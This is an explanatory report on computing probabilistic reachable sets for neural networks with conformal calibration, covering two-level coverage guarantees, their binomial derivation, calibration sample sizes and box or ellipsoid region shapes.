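# Probabilistic reachable sets for neural networks from conformal calibration

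## What a probabilistic reachable set is

A reachable set of a neural network is a region that contains every output the network can produce from a given set of inputs. Engineers compute reachable sets to check a network before they rely on it. If every point in the region is an acceptable output, no input in the given set can produce an unacceptable one. A probabilistic reachable set may miss a small fraction of the outputs when inputs are drawn at random from a stated distribution. Allowing these misses lets an analyst estimate the region by running the network many times, without examining its internal structure. Conformal inference (also known as conformal prediction) is the statistical technique that derives a guarantee from those runs.

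### One photograph, many darkened versions

A trained network is a fixed function f that takes a vector of numbers and returns another. For instance, a semantic segmentation network assigns each pixel of a photograph a class such as road, sky or pedestrian. It computes a number, called a logit, for each pixel and class, then gives each pixel the class with the largest logit. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) studied one such network, BiSeNet, which has 12.5 million parameters, on street scenes from the CamVid dataset. The photographs measure 720 by 960 pixels and there are 12 classes, so each output is a vector of 8,294,400 logits.

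The input set I consists of darkened versions of one photograph. The researchers pick some of its bright pixels (those with red, green and blue intensities all above 150 out of 255) and let each colour channel of each chosen pixel darken by its own amount, between a lower and an upper limit. In one test they picked 41,472 pixels, 6% of the image. With three channels per pixel, I is then a box in 124,416 dimensions. The researchers want to know which logit vectors the network can produce from inputs in this box, and whether any of them changes the label of a pixel.

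### Passing a set through the layers

A deterministic reachable set is a region R such that f(x) lies in R for every x in I. The whole output space meets this definition, so the difficulty is finding a region small enough to be informative. Verifiers, the programs that prove properties of networks, often do this by passing whole sets through the network one layer at a time. Linear layers are easy to handle because they turn one flat-sided set into another. The ReLU, a common activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, is harder. If a neuron's input is positive on one part of the set and negative on another, an exact computation has to split the set in two and track both pieces.

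A small network shows the trade-off between exactness and speed. Let x range from −1 to 1, let one neuron compute ReLU(x) and another ReLU(−x), and let the output be their sum, which is the absolute value of x. The outputs fill the interval from 0 to 1. A verifier that splits the input set at zero finds exactly that interval. A verifier that doesn't split the set and records only the range of each neuron gets 0 to 1 for both, adds the ranges and returns 0 to 2. This interval contains every output but is twice as long as necessary, because the two neurons never reach 1 for the same x. Practical tools involve the same trade-off. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference* (Hashemi, Qin and colleagues, 2023) describes an "exact-star" technique, which is exact but slow, and an "approx-star" technique, which is faster but may return a region that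 is too large.

Both options may be impractical for a large network. If k neurons can each be either active or inactive over the input set, the exact method may have to follow as many as 2^k pieces, which is more than 10^18 for sixty such neurons. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, part of the documentation for the NNV verification toolbox, gives this branching and the large number of outputs as reasons why deterministic methods become impractical. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues tried NNV and another established verifier, α,β-CROWN, on BiSeNet and on two medical-imaging networks of 5.5 and 14.8 million parameters. Both tools ran out of memory on a machine with 512 GB of RAM and 48 GB of GPU memory. The perturbations in these tests were large and the researchers were proposing an alternative, so the failure is little evidence about smaller networks or smaller input sets. The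 NNV documentation still recommends deterministic methods for small and medium networks.

### Leaving out a small fraction

A probabilistic reachable set is a region R that contains the network's output f(x) with probability at least 1 − ε when the input x is drawn from a probability distribution W over the input set I. The analyst chooses W and the small number ε beforehand.

A probabilistic reachable set is defined relative to a chosen distribution over the input set. In the toy network, let W be uniform between −1 and 1. The outputs are then uniform between 0 and 1, so the interval from 0 to 0.95 is a probabilistic reachable set for ε = 0.05. The interval from 0.05 to 1 also qualifies, so the set is not unique. If the inputs instead follow W′, which is uniform between 0.9 and 1, the interval from 0 to 0.95 contains only half of the outputs, even though the network and the input set are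 the same. A deterministic reachable set contains the output for every input in I, so it remains valid for every distribution over I.

W is usually uniform. Hashemi, Qin and colleagues suggest this as a practical choice, and the later work on segmentation networks follows it. For the darkened photograph, a uniform W means that 124,416 channel values vary independently, whereas a real shadow on a street darkens neighbouring pixels together. The guarantee still holds for the distribution that the analyst sampled, but it may not hold for other distributions or when an adversary picks the input. Even under W, the missing fraction ε can lie anywhere in the output space, including the part that matters most for safety.

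Large networks are one reason to accept the weaker definition. Another is that some systems have no useful deterministic reachable set. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if Gaussian noise acts on a system at every step, the states it can reach under all possible noise make up the entire state space. Any bounded region therefore excludes some states the system could reach.

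### Coverage and confidence

Nobody can write down the distribution of BiSeNet's outputs, so the analyst has to estimate the region from a sample. The sample may be unrepresentative, so the user states two numbers.

Suppose a wholesaler wants boxes that fit at least 95% of a very large melon harvest. She picks 59 melons at random, measures them, and orders boxes that just fit the largest. The coverage is the fraction of the harvest that fits. It is fixed once she orders, though she doesn't know it, and a different 59 melons would have led to a different box and a different coverage. The confidence is the probability, over the random draw of 59 melons, that the coverage is at least 95%. Her box falls short only if all 59 melons come from the smallest 95% of the harvest, which has a probability of 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. She can therefore state a coverage of at least 95% with just over 95%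 confidence, whereas with 58 melons the confidence would be just under 95%.

For a network, the harvest is the collection of outputs that W generates, and the box is the region R. The statement becomes

Pr[ Pr[ f(x) ∈ R ] ≥ 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability, called the coverage, is over a new input x from W, with the region already computed. The outer probability, called the confidence, is over the random sample from which the analyst computed the region. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, call these "two layers of probability". The literature calls the combination a PAC guarantee, and this report uses the term two-level guarantee. In the BiSeNet experiments, the coverage was 0.999 and the confidence 0.997, from 8,000 sampled outputs per region.

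Much of the conformal literature instead states a single number, a marginal guarantee, which bounds the coverage averaged over all the samples the analyst might have drawn. Huang and colleagues calculate that with 100 sampled scores and a target of 95%, the standard rule meets the target on average, but coverage falls below 95% in 43.6% of draws. An analyst who computes one reachable set has made only one draw, so the marginal guarantee gives little assurance about that set. The analyst can correct for this by making the region slightly larger than the standard rule requires, by an amount that depends on the desired confidence.

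Papers differ in their terminology, especially in how they use "confidence". When Hashemi, Qin and colleagues write of a "∆-confident" region, ∆ is a probability of containment, or coverage as defined above.

### One sample for the shape, another for the size

Unlike a melon, a vector of eight million logits has no obvious size, so the analyst first needs a nonconformity score, a single number that measures how far an output lies from a centre or from a prediction. The region consists of all outputs whose score is at most some threshold.

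Split conformal inference, the form commonly used for this purpose, chooses the score and the threshold separately, using two samples of inputs. The analyst runs the network on the first sample and uses the outputs to set the shape of the region, such as where its centre lies and how far it should stretch in each direction. This shape determines the score. The second sample, called the calibration sample, consists of m fresh inputs from W and determines the region's size. The analyst runs the network on these inputs, computes the m scores, sorts them and takes the ℓ-th smallest as the threshold. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues note that the first sample may come from any distribution over I, since a badly chosen shape does not invalidate the result, but the calibration sample has to come from W.

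Using the first sample both to place the centre and to set the threshold would invalidate the guarantee. The analyst has placed the centre among those outputs, so they tend to lie closer to it than new outputs will. At the extreme, a shape flexible enough to pass through every point of the first sample would give each point a score of zero. The threshold would then be zero, and the set would exclude nearly all new outputs.

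In the toy network with uniform W, suppose the first sample puts the centre at 0.5, so that the score of an output y is its distance from 0.5. The analyst draws 59 calibration outputs and finds that the largest score is 0.49. The region runs from 0.01 to 0.99 and its coverage is 0.98, which is easy to check here only because we know the true distribution. If the analyst had put the centre at 3, the largest score might have been 2.98, giving a region from 0.02 to 5.98. Its coverage would still be 0.98, but the network could not produce outputs in about five sixths of it. This pattern is general. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) stress in their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that marginal coverage holds even with an extremely poor model. They call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method, because a poor score yields regions too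 large to be informative.

The guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it makes no assumption about the shape of the output distribution. It does assume that the draws are independent and identically distributed. Draws are independent if the result of one carries no information about the rest, and identically distributed if they all come from the same distribution. An analyst who generates calibration inputs from W with a random number generator gets both properties by construction. Calibration cannot establish whether the inputs to a deployed network will also come from W.

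A weaker property, exchangeability, is enough for the marginal guarantee. Random quantities are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. Cards from a well-shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent, since an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely. The marginal guarantee requires only that a new score is equally likely to fall in any position among the calibration scores, and exchangeability ensures this. The two-level guarantee requires more than exchangeability. Both Huang and colleagues and Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, state it for independent draws from the same distribution.

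The input set I and the region are both specific to one photograph, so for each new photograph the analyst has to draw a new calibration sample and run it through the network. According to the NNV documentation, this is the most computationally demanding part of the method.

### From tolerance limits to large networks

The melon calculation is much older than neural networks. In 1941 Samuel Wilks worked on tolerance limits, and his equation, the subject of *Wilks Tolerance Limit Sample Sizes*, gives the number of draws needed for the extremes of a sample to enclose a desired proportion of any continuous population with a specified probability. An early report by Proschan separates intervals that contain a given proportion on average from intervals that contain at least that proportion a stated share of the time, which is the distinction between a marginal and a two-level guarantee. Vovk and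 colleagues introduced conformal prediction in 1999, and the split form followed in 2002 to save computation. Vovk's 2012 paper proved the two-level guarantee for the split form and also showed how to deduce it from the classical theory of tolerance regions. Hashemi, Qin and colleagues brought the method to dynamical systems in 2023. They trained a simpler model of the system, computed that model's reachable set and enlarged it by a calibrated bound on the model's error. *Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction* (2023) gives the same kind of guarantee by a different method, and with 2,000 calibration samples it puts the missed fraction at about 0.002 with 99% confidence. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) addresses systems whose behaviour in use differs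 from the sampled behaviour. In 2025 Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues extended the approach to large segmentation networks in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*. Their worked example uses 200,000 calibration draws and the third-largest score to reach a coverage of 0.9999 with a confidence above 0.999999.

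## How sorted scores yield the coverage guarantee

When the threshold is the ℓ-th smallest of m calibration scores, its coverage is unknown and varies from one calibration sample to the next. But the distribution of this coverage is the same for every continuous distribution of scores, so the analyst can calculate in advance how often it will fall below a target.

Let S be the score of a new output drawn under W, and let F be the distribution function of the scores, so that F(s) is the probability that S is at most s. A new output lies in a region with threshold t exactly when its score is at most t, so the region has coverage F(t). The computed region's threshold is S_(ℓ), the ℓ-th smallest calibration score, so its coverage is F(S_(ℓ)). This coverage is random before calibration because S_(ℓ) is random.

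### Turning the scores into uniform numbers

Suppose for now that F is continuous, so no single score value has positive probability and ties essentially never happen. Angelopoulos and colleagues find the distribution of the coverage by applying F to the scores. Let U = F(S), and pick any u strictly between 0 and 1. Because F is continuous, there is a score s with F(s) = u (if there are several, take the largest). U is at most u exactly when S is at most s, which has probability F(s) = u. Since this holds for every such u, U is uniform between 0 and 1.

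In the toy network with uniform inputs, the output is uniform between 0 and 1 and the score is its distance from 0.5. The score's distribution function is therefore F(s) = 2s, which maps calibration scores of 0.10, 0.31 and 0.49 to 0.20, 0.62 and 0.98. If the analyst had used the squared distance instead, the scores would have been 0.0100, 0.0961 and 0.2401, and the distribution function would have been 2√s. The three resulting values would have been the same, because rescaling the scores also changes F in a way that cancels the rescaling.

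F never decreases, so it maps the ℓ-th smallest score to the ℓ-th smallest transformed value. The coverage F(S_(ℓ)) therefore equals U_(ℓ), the ℓ-th smallest of m independent uniform numbers. The analyst doesn't know F and so can't compute U_(ℓ) for a given sample, but the distribution of U_(ℓ) depends only on m and ℓ.

### The beta distribution of the coverage

The density of U_(ℓ) follows from counting. For the ℓ-th smallest of m uniform numbers to land in a tiny interval of length du at u, one number has to fall in the interval, ℓ − 1 numbers below it and m − ℓ above it. Any particular assignment of the m numbers to these roles has probability u^(ℓ−1) · (1 − u)^(m−ℓ) · du, and there are m! / ((ℓ − 1)! (m − ℓ)!) such assignments. The density is therefore

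m! / ((ℓ − 1)! (m − ℓ)!) · u^(ℓ−1) · (1 − u)^(m−ℓ).

This is the beta distribution Beta(ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ), which has mean ℓ/(m + 1) and variance ℓ(m + 1 − ℓ) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2)).

The mean coverage is ℓ/(m + 1), which we can show without integration. The m uniform numbers cut the interval from 0 to 1 into m + 1 gaps, and the coverage is the total length of the first ℓ gaps. If we place m + 1 random points on a circle of circumference 1 and cut the circle open at one of them, the other m points are uniform along the resulting line. By symmetry, the gaps on the circle all have the same average length. Their lengths sum to 1, so each gap averages 1/(m + 1), and the first ℓ gaps have an average total length of ℓ/(m + 1).

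Classical tolerance regions also have beta-distributed coverage, for the same reason. As Vovk recounts, Tukey (1947) called the pieces of space between neighbouring sample points "statistically equivalent blocks", and a tolerance region is formed by discarding some of these blocks.

### The average and the marginal guarantee

The marginal guarantee concerns the mean coverage, ℓ/(m + 1). To bring it to at least 1 − ε, the analyst needs ℓ ≥ (m + 1)(1 − ε). The smallest whole number that meets this condition gives the standard rule,

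ℓ = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

With m = 100 and ε = 0.05, the product is 95.95, so the rule picks the 96th score. By exchangeability, a new score is equally likely to fall in any of the m + 1 = 101 places among the calibration scores, and 95 of those places are at or below the 95th score. The 95th score would therefore cover exactly 95% of the calibration sample but only 95/101, or 94.1%, of new outputs on average.

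If the sample is so small that (m + 1)(1 − ε) is greater than m, no calibration score is large enough and the threshold has to be infinite. For ε = 0.05, the analyst needs at least 19 scores to get a bounded region. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with continuous scores the average coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(m + 1), which is about one percentage point when m = 100.

For m = 100 and ℓ = 96, the coverage has a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points, so the rule falls short of its 95% target in 43.6% of draws. A larger sample makes shortfalls smaller but slightly more common, with their proportion approaching one half. With m = 10,000, the rule picks the 9,501st score and falls short in about 49% of draws, but the standard deviation is only 0.2 points. At that sample size, the marginal rule may be sufficient for an analyst who can accept 94.8% coverage instead of 95%,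 but it will miss a strict 95% requirement about half the time.

Vovk ran a small experiment that shows the spread. He shuffled the 4,601 messages of Spambase, a public collection of spam and ordinary email, and used 2,602 to train a classifier, 999 to calibrate it with ε = 0.05 and 1,000 to test it. Over eight random seeds, the sets of predicted labels missed the true label for between 4.1% and 7.7% of the test messages, averaging 5.75%. Under the beta distribution, calibrating on 999 scores should give the error rate a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, and testing on only 1,000 messages raises the total to about 1 point. Seven of the eight results lie within two points of the 5% target, and the eighth, 7.7%, is high. Vovk sees no gross violation and adds that other seeds usually gave fewer errors. Eight overlapping splits of one data set can't test the theory closely, but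 they show that it would be misleading to read "5%" as the error rate of any one calibrated predictor.

### The lower tail and the two-level guarantee

For the two-level guarantee, we need the probability that the coverage falls below 1 − ε. This probability is the integral of the beta density from 0 to 1 − ε, but it can also be written as a sum that is easier to understand.

The coverage U_(ℓ) is below 1 − ε exactly when at least ℓ of the m uniform numbers are below 1 − ε. This is the same as saying that at most m − ℓ of them are at or above 1 − ε. Each number is at or above 1 − ε with probability ε, independently of the others, so the count of such numbers has a binomial distribution with m trials and success probability ε. Hence

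Pr[ coverage < 1 − ε ] = Pr[ Binomial(m, ε) ≤ m − ℓ ] = Σ C(m, j) · ε^j · (1 − ε)^(m−j),

where j runs from 0 to m − ℓ and C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from m. The confidence is 1 minus this sum.

An output is extreme if its score is in the top fraction ε of the score distribution. A calibration sample of m outputs should contain about mε extreme ones. The analyst sets the threshold so that m − ℓ sampled scores lie above it. If the sample contains more than m − ℓ extreme outputs, at least one of them is at or below the threshold, so the region covers at least 1 − ε of the output distribution. Coverage can fall below 1 − ε only if the sample has m − ℓ or fewer extreme outputs, and the guarantee requires enough samples to make that unlikely. This step relies on independence, because the number of extreme outputs need not be binomial if the draws influence one another.

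Vovk states the guarantee in this form, although his scores are reversed, so small values mark the unusual examples. He also proves that for continuous scores the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If the binomial sum exceeds δ, the rule falls short of the target coverage with probability greater than δ, whatever the distribution. The formula's sample sizes are therefore exact for this method, and a better proof could not reduce them. VeriVITAL's documentation writes the confidence as 1 − betacdf(ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ) evaluated at 1 − ε, which is the same number by the argument above.

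For m = 100 and ε = 0.05, the binomial sum gives the chance that coverage will fall below 95% as 43.6% for the 96th score, 25.8% for the 97th, 11.8% for the 98th, 3.7% for the 99th and 0.6% for the largest. An analyst who wants 95% confidence therefore has to use the 99th score, which raises average coverage to 98%. Huang and colleagues state the general rule as finding the largest number of scores that may lie above the threshold while the binomial sum stays at or below δ. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the same correction as running the standard rule with a smaller ε. The correction shrinks as the sample grows. With m = 1,000, the marginal rule picks the 951st score and the two-level rule the 962nd, so average coverage rises only from 95.0% to 96.1%.

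If ℓ = m, the threshold is the largest score and the sum has a single term, (1 − ε)^m, as in the calculation with 59 melons. The smallest sample size that works for a given ε and δ is ln δ / ln(1 − ε), rounded up. With a smaller sample, even using the largest score as the threshold does not give the required guarantee.

The BiSeNet figures are for m = 8,000 and ℓ = 7,999, so the threshold is the second-largest score. With ε = 0.001, the expected number of extreme outputs in the sample is 8. The chance of drawing none is 0.999^8000, or 0.00033, and the chance of drawing exactly one is 0.00268. These sum to 0.0030, so the region has coverage of at least 0.999 with confidence 0.997. An example in VeriVITAL's documentation uses m = 100,000, ℓ = 99,999 and ε = 0.0001, which raises the expected number of extreme outputs to 10. The chances of drawing none and exactly one are then 0.000045 and 0.000454,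 so the confidence is 0.9995.

The variance of the coverage alone would be a misleading measure of reliability here, although the same documentation cites its small value, 3.123 × 10⁻⁸ for the setting with 8,000 samples, as a sign of how reliable the method can be. The missed fraction averages 0.00025 with a standard deviation of 0.00018, so the permitted 0.001 is more than four standard deviations above the average. If the missed fraction were normally distributed, it would exceed 0.001 about once in 90,000 draws. It actually does so about once in 330, because the beta distribution is skewed when the coverage is this close to 1. The binomial sum accounts for this skew and is hardly more work to compute.

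All of these probabilities assume that the analyst fixes ℓ before looking at the scores. Suppose she draws 59 scores, planning to use the largest, but finds it inconveniently large and uses the second-largest instead. The confidence for ℓ = 58 is only 80%, and an analyst who is prepared to switch after seeing the scores can claim no more than that. Dietrich and colleagues warn of a related mistake, in which the analyst counts how many sampled outputs fall outside a given region and then treats that count as though she had chosen it in advance. They correct this by requiring the bound to hold for all m + 1 possible counts at once, which splits the permitted failure probability δ into shares of δ/(m + 1), one for each count.

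### Tied scores

Ties can occur when some score value has positive probability, as with a score that counts relabelled pixels and so takes only whole-number values. F then jumps at those values, and F(S) is no longer uniform. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the probability that F(S) is at most u is u or less, whereas for a uniform number it is exactly u. The ℓ-th smallest of m such values is therefore no more likely to be at most u than the ℓ-th smallest of m uniform numbers, so the chance of falling short is at most what the binomial formula gives.

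Breaking ties at random also shows that the guarantee holds when scores are tied. If each output gets a random number that orders it among outputs with equal scores, no ties remain. The argument for continuous scores then applies to the region of all outputs that come no later than the ℓ-th calibration output in this refined order. The reported region contains all of these outputs, plus any later ones whose scores equal the threshold, so its coverage is at least as high.

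Suppose, for instance, that darkening a photograph relabels no pixels for 90% of the inputs and one pixel for the other 10%. The threshold can only be 0 or 1, which gives a coverage of 90% or 100%. With 59 samples and the largest score as the threshold, the coverage is 90% only if none of the 59 outputs has a relabelled pixel. The probability of this is 0.9^59, or 0.2%, so the region has at least 95% coverage with 99.8% confidence. The formula for continuous scores gives only 95% confidence. However, an analyst who asks for 95% coverage gets a region with 100% coverage, because no threshold gives a coverage between 90% and 100%.

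The argument depends on the region including outputs whose score equals the threshold. VeriVITAL's example with 100,000 samples uses a strict inequality, which makes no difference for continuous scores but could invalidate the guarantee when scores are tied. In the relabelling example, keeping only the scores below 1 would reduce the coverage from 100% to 90%.

The early theory of tolerance regions also had to assume continuity. Vovk writes that Scheffé and Tukey had removed this assumption for the simplest kind of region by 1945, and that Tukey (1948) and then Fraser and Wormleighton (1951) removed it more generally.

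### How many samples to draw

The table gives the smallest calibration sample for which the binomial sum is at most δ. The last four columns differ in m − ℓ, the number of scores the analyst leaves above the threshold.

| Coverage 1 − ε | Confidence 1 − δ | m − ℓ = 0 | m − ℓ = 1 | m − ℓ = 2 | m − ℓ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 336 |
| 95% | 99.9% | 135 | 181 | 220 | 476 |
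| 99% | 95% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 1,693 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 688 | 920 | 1,119 | 2,407 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 16,959 |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 6,905 | 9,230 | 11,225 | 24,127 |
| 99.99% | 95% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 | 169,619 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 69,075 | 92,331 | 112,285 | 241,333 |

Raising the coverage increases the required sample size much more than raising the confidence does. Cutting the missed fraction by a factor of ten multiplies the sample size by about ten, because the analyst needs roughly the same number of extreme outputs and they are ten times rarer. Cutting the failure probability by a factor of fifty, from 5% to 0.1%, multiplies the sample size by only 2.3 if the threshold is the largest score, and by 1.4 if ten scores lie above the threshold.

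Leaving scores above the threshold also requires more samples, but it gives a tighter region. With 59 samples and the largest score as the threshold, the region misses 1/60 of the outputs on average, although the target permits 1/20. It is larger than necessary because a threshold taken from a small sample needs a wide safety margin. With 336 samples and ten scores above the threshold, the region misses 11/337 of the outputs on average, about two thirds of what the target permits.

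How much this shrinks the region depends on how thinly the highest scores are spread. In the toy network the largest possible score is 0.5, and the average threshold falls only from 0.492 to 0.484. Suppose instead that the scores have a long tail, with a fraction 1/s of them above s for every s greater than 1. Then a threshold of 60 misses 1/60 of the outputs, a threshold of about 31 misses 11/337, and a threshold of 20 misses exactly 5%. Here, 277 further runs of the network roughly halve the region's width in every direction. A single odd output affects the largest score most, so leaving a few scores above the threshold also makes the result more stable from one calibration to the next.

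The BiSeNet experiment used the second-largest of 8,000 scores for each region. Using the largest score would have given the same coverage and confidence with about 5,800 samples per region, or about 2,200 fewer runs. With all 8,000 samples, using the largest score would have raised the confidence from 0.997 to 0.9997, but the region would have been at least as large.

Simpler formulas exist, but they can require far more samples. One of Vovk's results uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expected value. It requires more than −ln δ / (2ε²) calibration samples. For 95% coverage with 95% confidence, that means 600 samples where 59 suffice. For the BiSeNet targets, it means about 2.9 million where the researchers used 8,000. The gap widens because Hoeffding's bound does not account for how rare extreme outputs are,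 and the number of rare events in a sample fluctuates much less than the sample's size would allow. Vovk calls the bound "somewhat crude" and gives the binomial version as the precise one. The cruder formula still shows that the error in the coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/√m when ε is fixed.

### Why the size of the network does not enter

The binomial formula depends only on m, ℓ and ε. BiSeNet contributes to the calculation only through its scores, one per run, so a network with a single neuron would need the same 8,000 samples for the same guarantee. For this reason, Hashemi and colleagues call their method architecture-agnostic. The network's size affects only how long each run takes.

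The guarantee applies to all the logits at once. VeriVITAL's documentation defines the score as the largest of the scaled deviations of the individual logits from the centre. If that largest deviation is at most the threshold, so are all the others, and the whole output vector lies in the region. Calibrating each logit separately would take far more samples. To limit the total missed fraction to 0.001 by adding up the misses of 8,294,400 logits, the analyst would have to limit each one to about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. This would take about 25 billion samples even at 95% confidence for a single logit. Huang and colleagues also use the largest deviation for systems that evolve over time. They score a whole trajectory by its largest scaled prediction error at any step, so 59 trajectories are enough for 95% coverage and 95% confidence, regardless of the number of steps.

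The calibration sample size is independent of the dimension only because the analyst fixes the region's shape before calibration, which leaves only the threshold to estimate. *Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction* discusses an earlier bound by Devonport and colleagues (2021) for a method that uses the same sample to fit a polynomial and set the threshold. The sample size in that bound includes a term for the number of polynomial coefficients, which grows quickly with the dimension. For a system with two state variables and a polynomial of degree 8, the bound requires more than 30,000 samples to reach 95% coverage with 95% confidence. With a separate calibration sample, 59 are enough for the same guarantee, in addition to those used to fit the polynomial. The later paper lists the earlier bound as a conjecture, on the grounds that its proof appears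 to overlook the dependence between the polynomial and the points that set its threshold.

The number of outputs doesn't affect the required sample, but it makes a good shape much harder to find.

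## From one score to a region in many dimensions

A network may return millions of numbers in each run, but calibration uses only one score per run. The score must therefore combine the deviations of all the outputs, and its formula determines the shape of the region. The simplest shape is a box, which gives each output its own interval.

### Building the box

To build a box, Hashemi and colleagues first run the network on a training sample of t inputs. The centre c is the average of the t outputs, coordinate by coordinate. Each coordinate k also gets a width τ_k, the largest distance between c(k) and the k-th coordinate of any training output. The score of an output y is its largest deviation from the centre, measured in these widths:

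R(y) = max over k of |y(k) − c(k)| / τ_k.

If calibration gives the threshold R_(ℓ), the box runs from c(k) − τ_k R_(ℓ) to c(k) + τ_k R_(ℓ) in each coordinate k.

The score R(y) is at most R_(ℓ) exactly when |y(k) − c(k)| ≤ τ_k R_(ℓ) for every k, that is, when y lies in the box. The guarantee for the score therefore applies to the whole box, with no correction for the number of coordinates. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) uses the same argument to cover every time step of a trajectory with one threshold.

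The training sample alone would not give a reliable box. In any one coordinate, a new output has about a 1 in t + 1 chance of deviating further from the centre than all t training outputs. With 4,000 training outputs and BiSeNet's 8,294,400 logits, a new output would exceed the largest training deviation at about 2,000 logits on average. Calibration rescales all the intervals by a common factor so that the box contains the required fraction of whole outputs.

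If a coordinate never varied in the training sample, its width would be zero and computing the score would require dividing by zero. Hashemi and colleagues therefore set a floor for the widths, equal to 10⁻⁵ times the average absolute deviation over all coordinates and training outputs. But if a coordinate at this floor moves by just that average deviation in a calibration run, the run's score is at least 100,000. If that score became the threshold, every interval would stretch to at least 100,000 times its training width. The box would still satisfy the guarantee, but it would be too large to be useful.

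### A two-output example

Suppose a network has two outputs and the training sample gives (6, 1), (8, 3), (10, 2), (12, 4) and (14, 5). The centre is (10, 3). The widths are the largest deviations from the centre, which are 4 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second. The table lists nine calibration outputs in order of their scores.

| Calibration output | First deviation ÷ 4 | Second deviation ÷ 2 | Score |
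|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 3.2) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| (10.4, 3.6) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| (9.4, 2.2) | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| (8, 2.6) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| (9, 1.8) | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| (13, 4) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| (6.4, 1.4) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| (12, 5.2) | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| (15, 4.6) | 1.25 | 0.80 | 1.25 |

The analyst decided beforehand to use the largest score, so the threshold is 1.25. The half-widths are 4 × 1.25 = 5 and 2 × 1.25 = 2.5, and the box runs from 5 to 15 in the first coordinate and from 0.5 to 5.5 in the second. A new output of (13, 5.6) would have a score of 1.3 and lie outside the box, because its second coordinate is above 5.5. Boxes built this way from nine calibration outputs cover 90% of new outputs on average. They cover at least 70% with 96% confidence, since 0.7^9 is about 0.04.

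Without the widths, the score would be the largest raw deviation and the threshold would be 5. The second interval would then run from −2 to 8, twice as long as before, only because the first output varies more. Fan and Sesia (2025), in *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization*, warn that one noisy output can widen the intervals of all the others. Their method estimates the scales from the calibration data, so it needs no separate sample, but showing that the guarantee still holds takes a more elaborate argument.

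### Calibrating each output separately

An analyst could instead calibrate an interval for each output and then combine the intervals. If 1,000 outputs were independent and each interval covered 95%, all the outputs for a new input would fall inside their intervals with probability 0.95^1000, or about 5 × 10⁻²³. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the permitted miss rate equally among the intervals. For 95% joint coverage, each interval may miss its output only 0.005% of the time. This works because, by the union bound, the probability that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of their individual miss probabilities.

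As with BiSeNet's logits, the analyst needs a large sample because each interval may miss only a tiny fraction of runs. Under the marginal rule, bounded intervals require at least 19,999 calibration runs, compared with 19 for the single score. For a two-level guarantee with 95% confidence, she must also divide the permitted 5% chance of failure among the 1,000 intervals, and she needs about 198,000 runs instead of 59. Even in the two-output example, the nine runs would be too few for a marginal target of 90%, because each interval would need 95% coverage, which requires at least 19 runs.

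With enough samples, how much the Bonferroni correction enlarges the box depends on how the outputs vary together. Suppose that each of the 1,000 outputs follows a normal distribution. If they are independent, the Bonferroni intervals extend 4.06 standard deviations to each side of the centre and the single-score intervals 4.05, so the correction adds almost nothing. If all 1,000 outputs rise and fall together, the Bonferroni intervals stay at 4.06 standard deviations, but the single-score intervals extend only 1.96. The Bonferroni intervals are wider because the union bound allows for the worst case, in which no two intervals ever fail on the same sample, while the single score uses the largest deviation across the outputs and so reflects their actual dependence.

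Fan and Sesia also attribute the excess size to this worst-case assumption, and *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes boxes with such corrections as often very conservative. The difference is larger when the scores have long tails, because their extreme quantiles are further apart. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) compares a joint score with the union bound in two case studies and reports a larger improvement where the scores have longer tails.

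### Ellipsoids and polynomial regions

A box ignores correlation between outputs. In the two-output example, the second output tends to be high when the first is high, with a correlation of 0.9 in the training sample. Yet the box contains the point (6, 5), where the first output is low and the second is high. The Mahalanobis distance is a score that takes account of correlation. Its square is

(y − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − c),

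where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training outputs. The distance is large when y deviates in a direction in which the training outputs varied little. Points at equal distance from the centre form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions.

In the example, Σ has variances 8 and 2 and covariance 3.6. The largest squared distance among the nine calibration outputs is 4.95, at (12, 5.2). The resulting ellipse has an area of 27, compared with 50 for the box. The squared distance of (6, 5) is 40, so the ellipse excludes that point. Both regions have the same guarantee, provided the analyst chose between them before seeing the calibration outputs.

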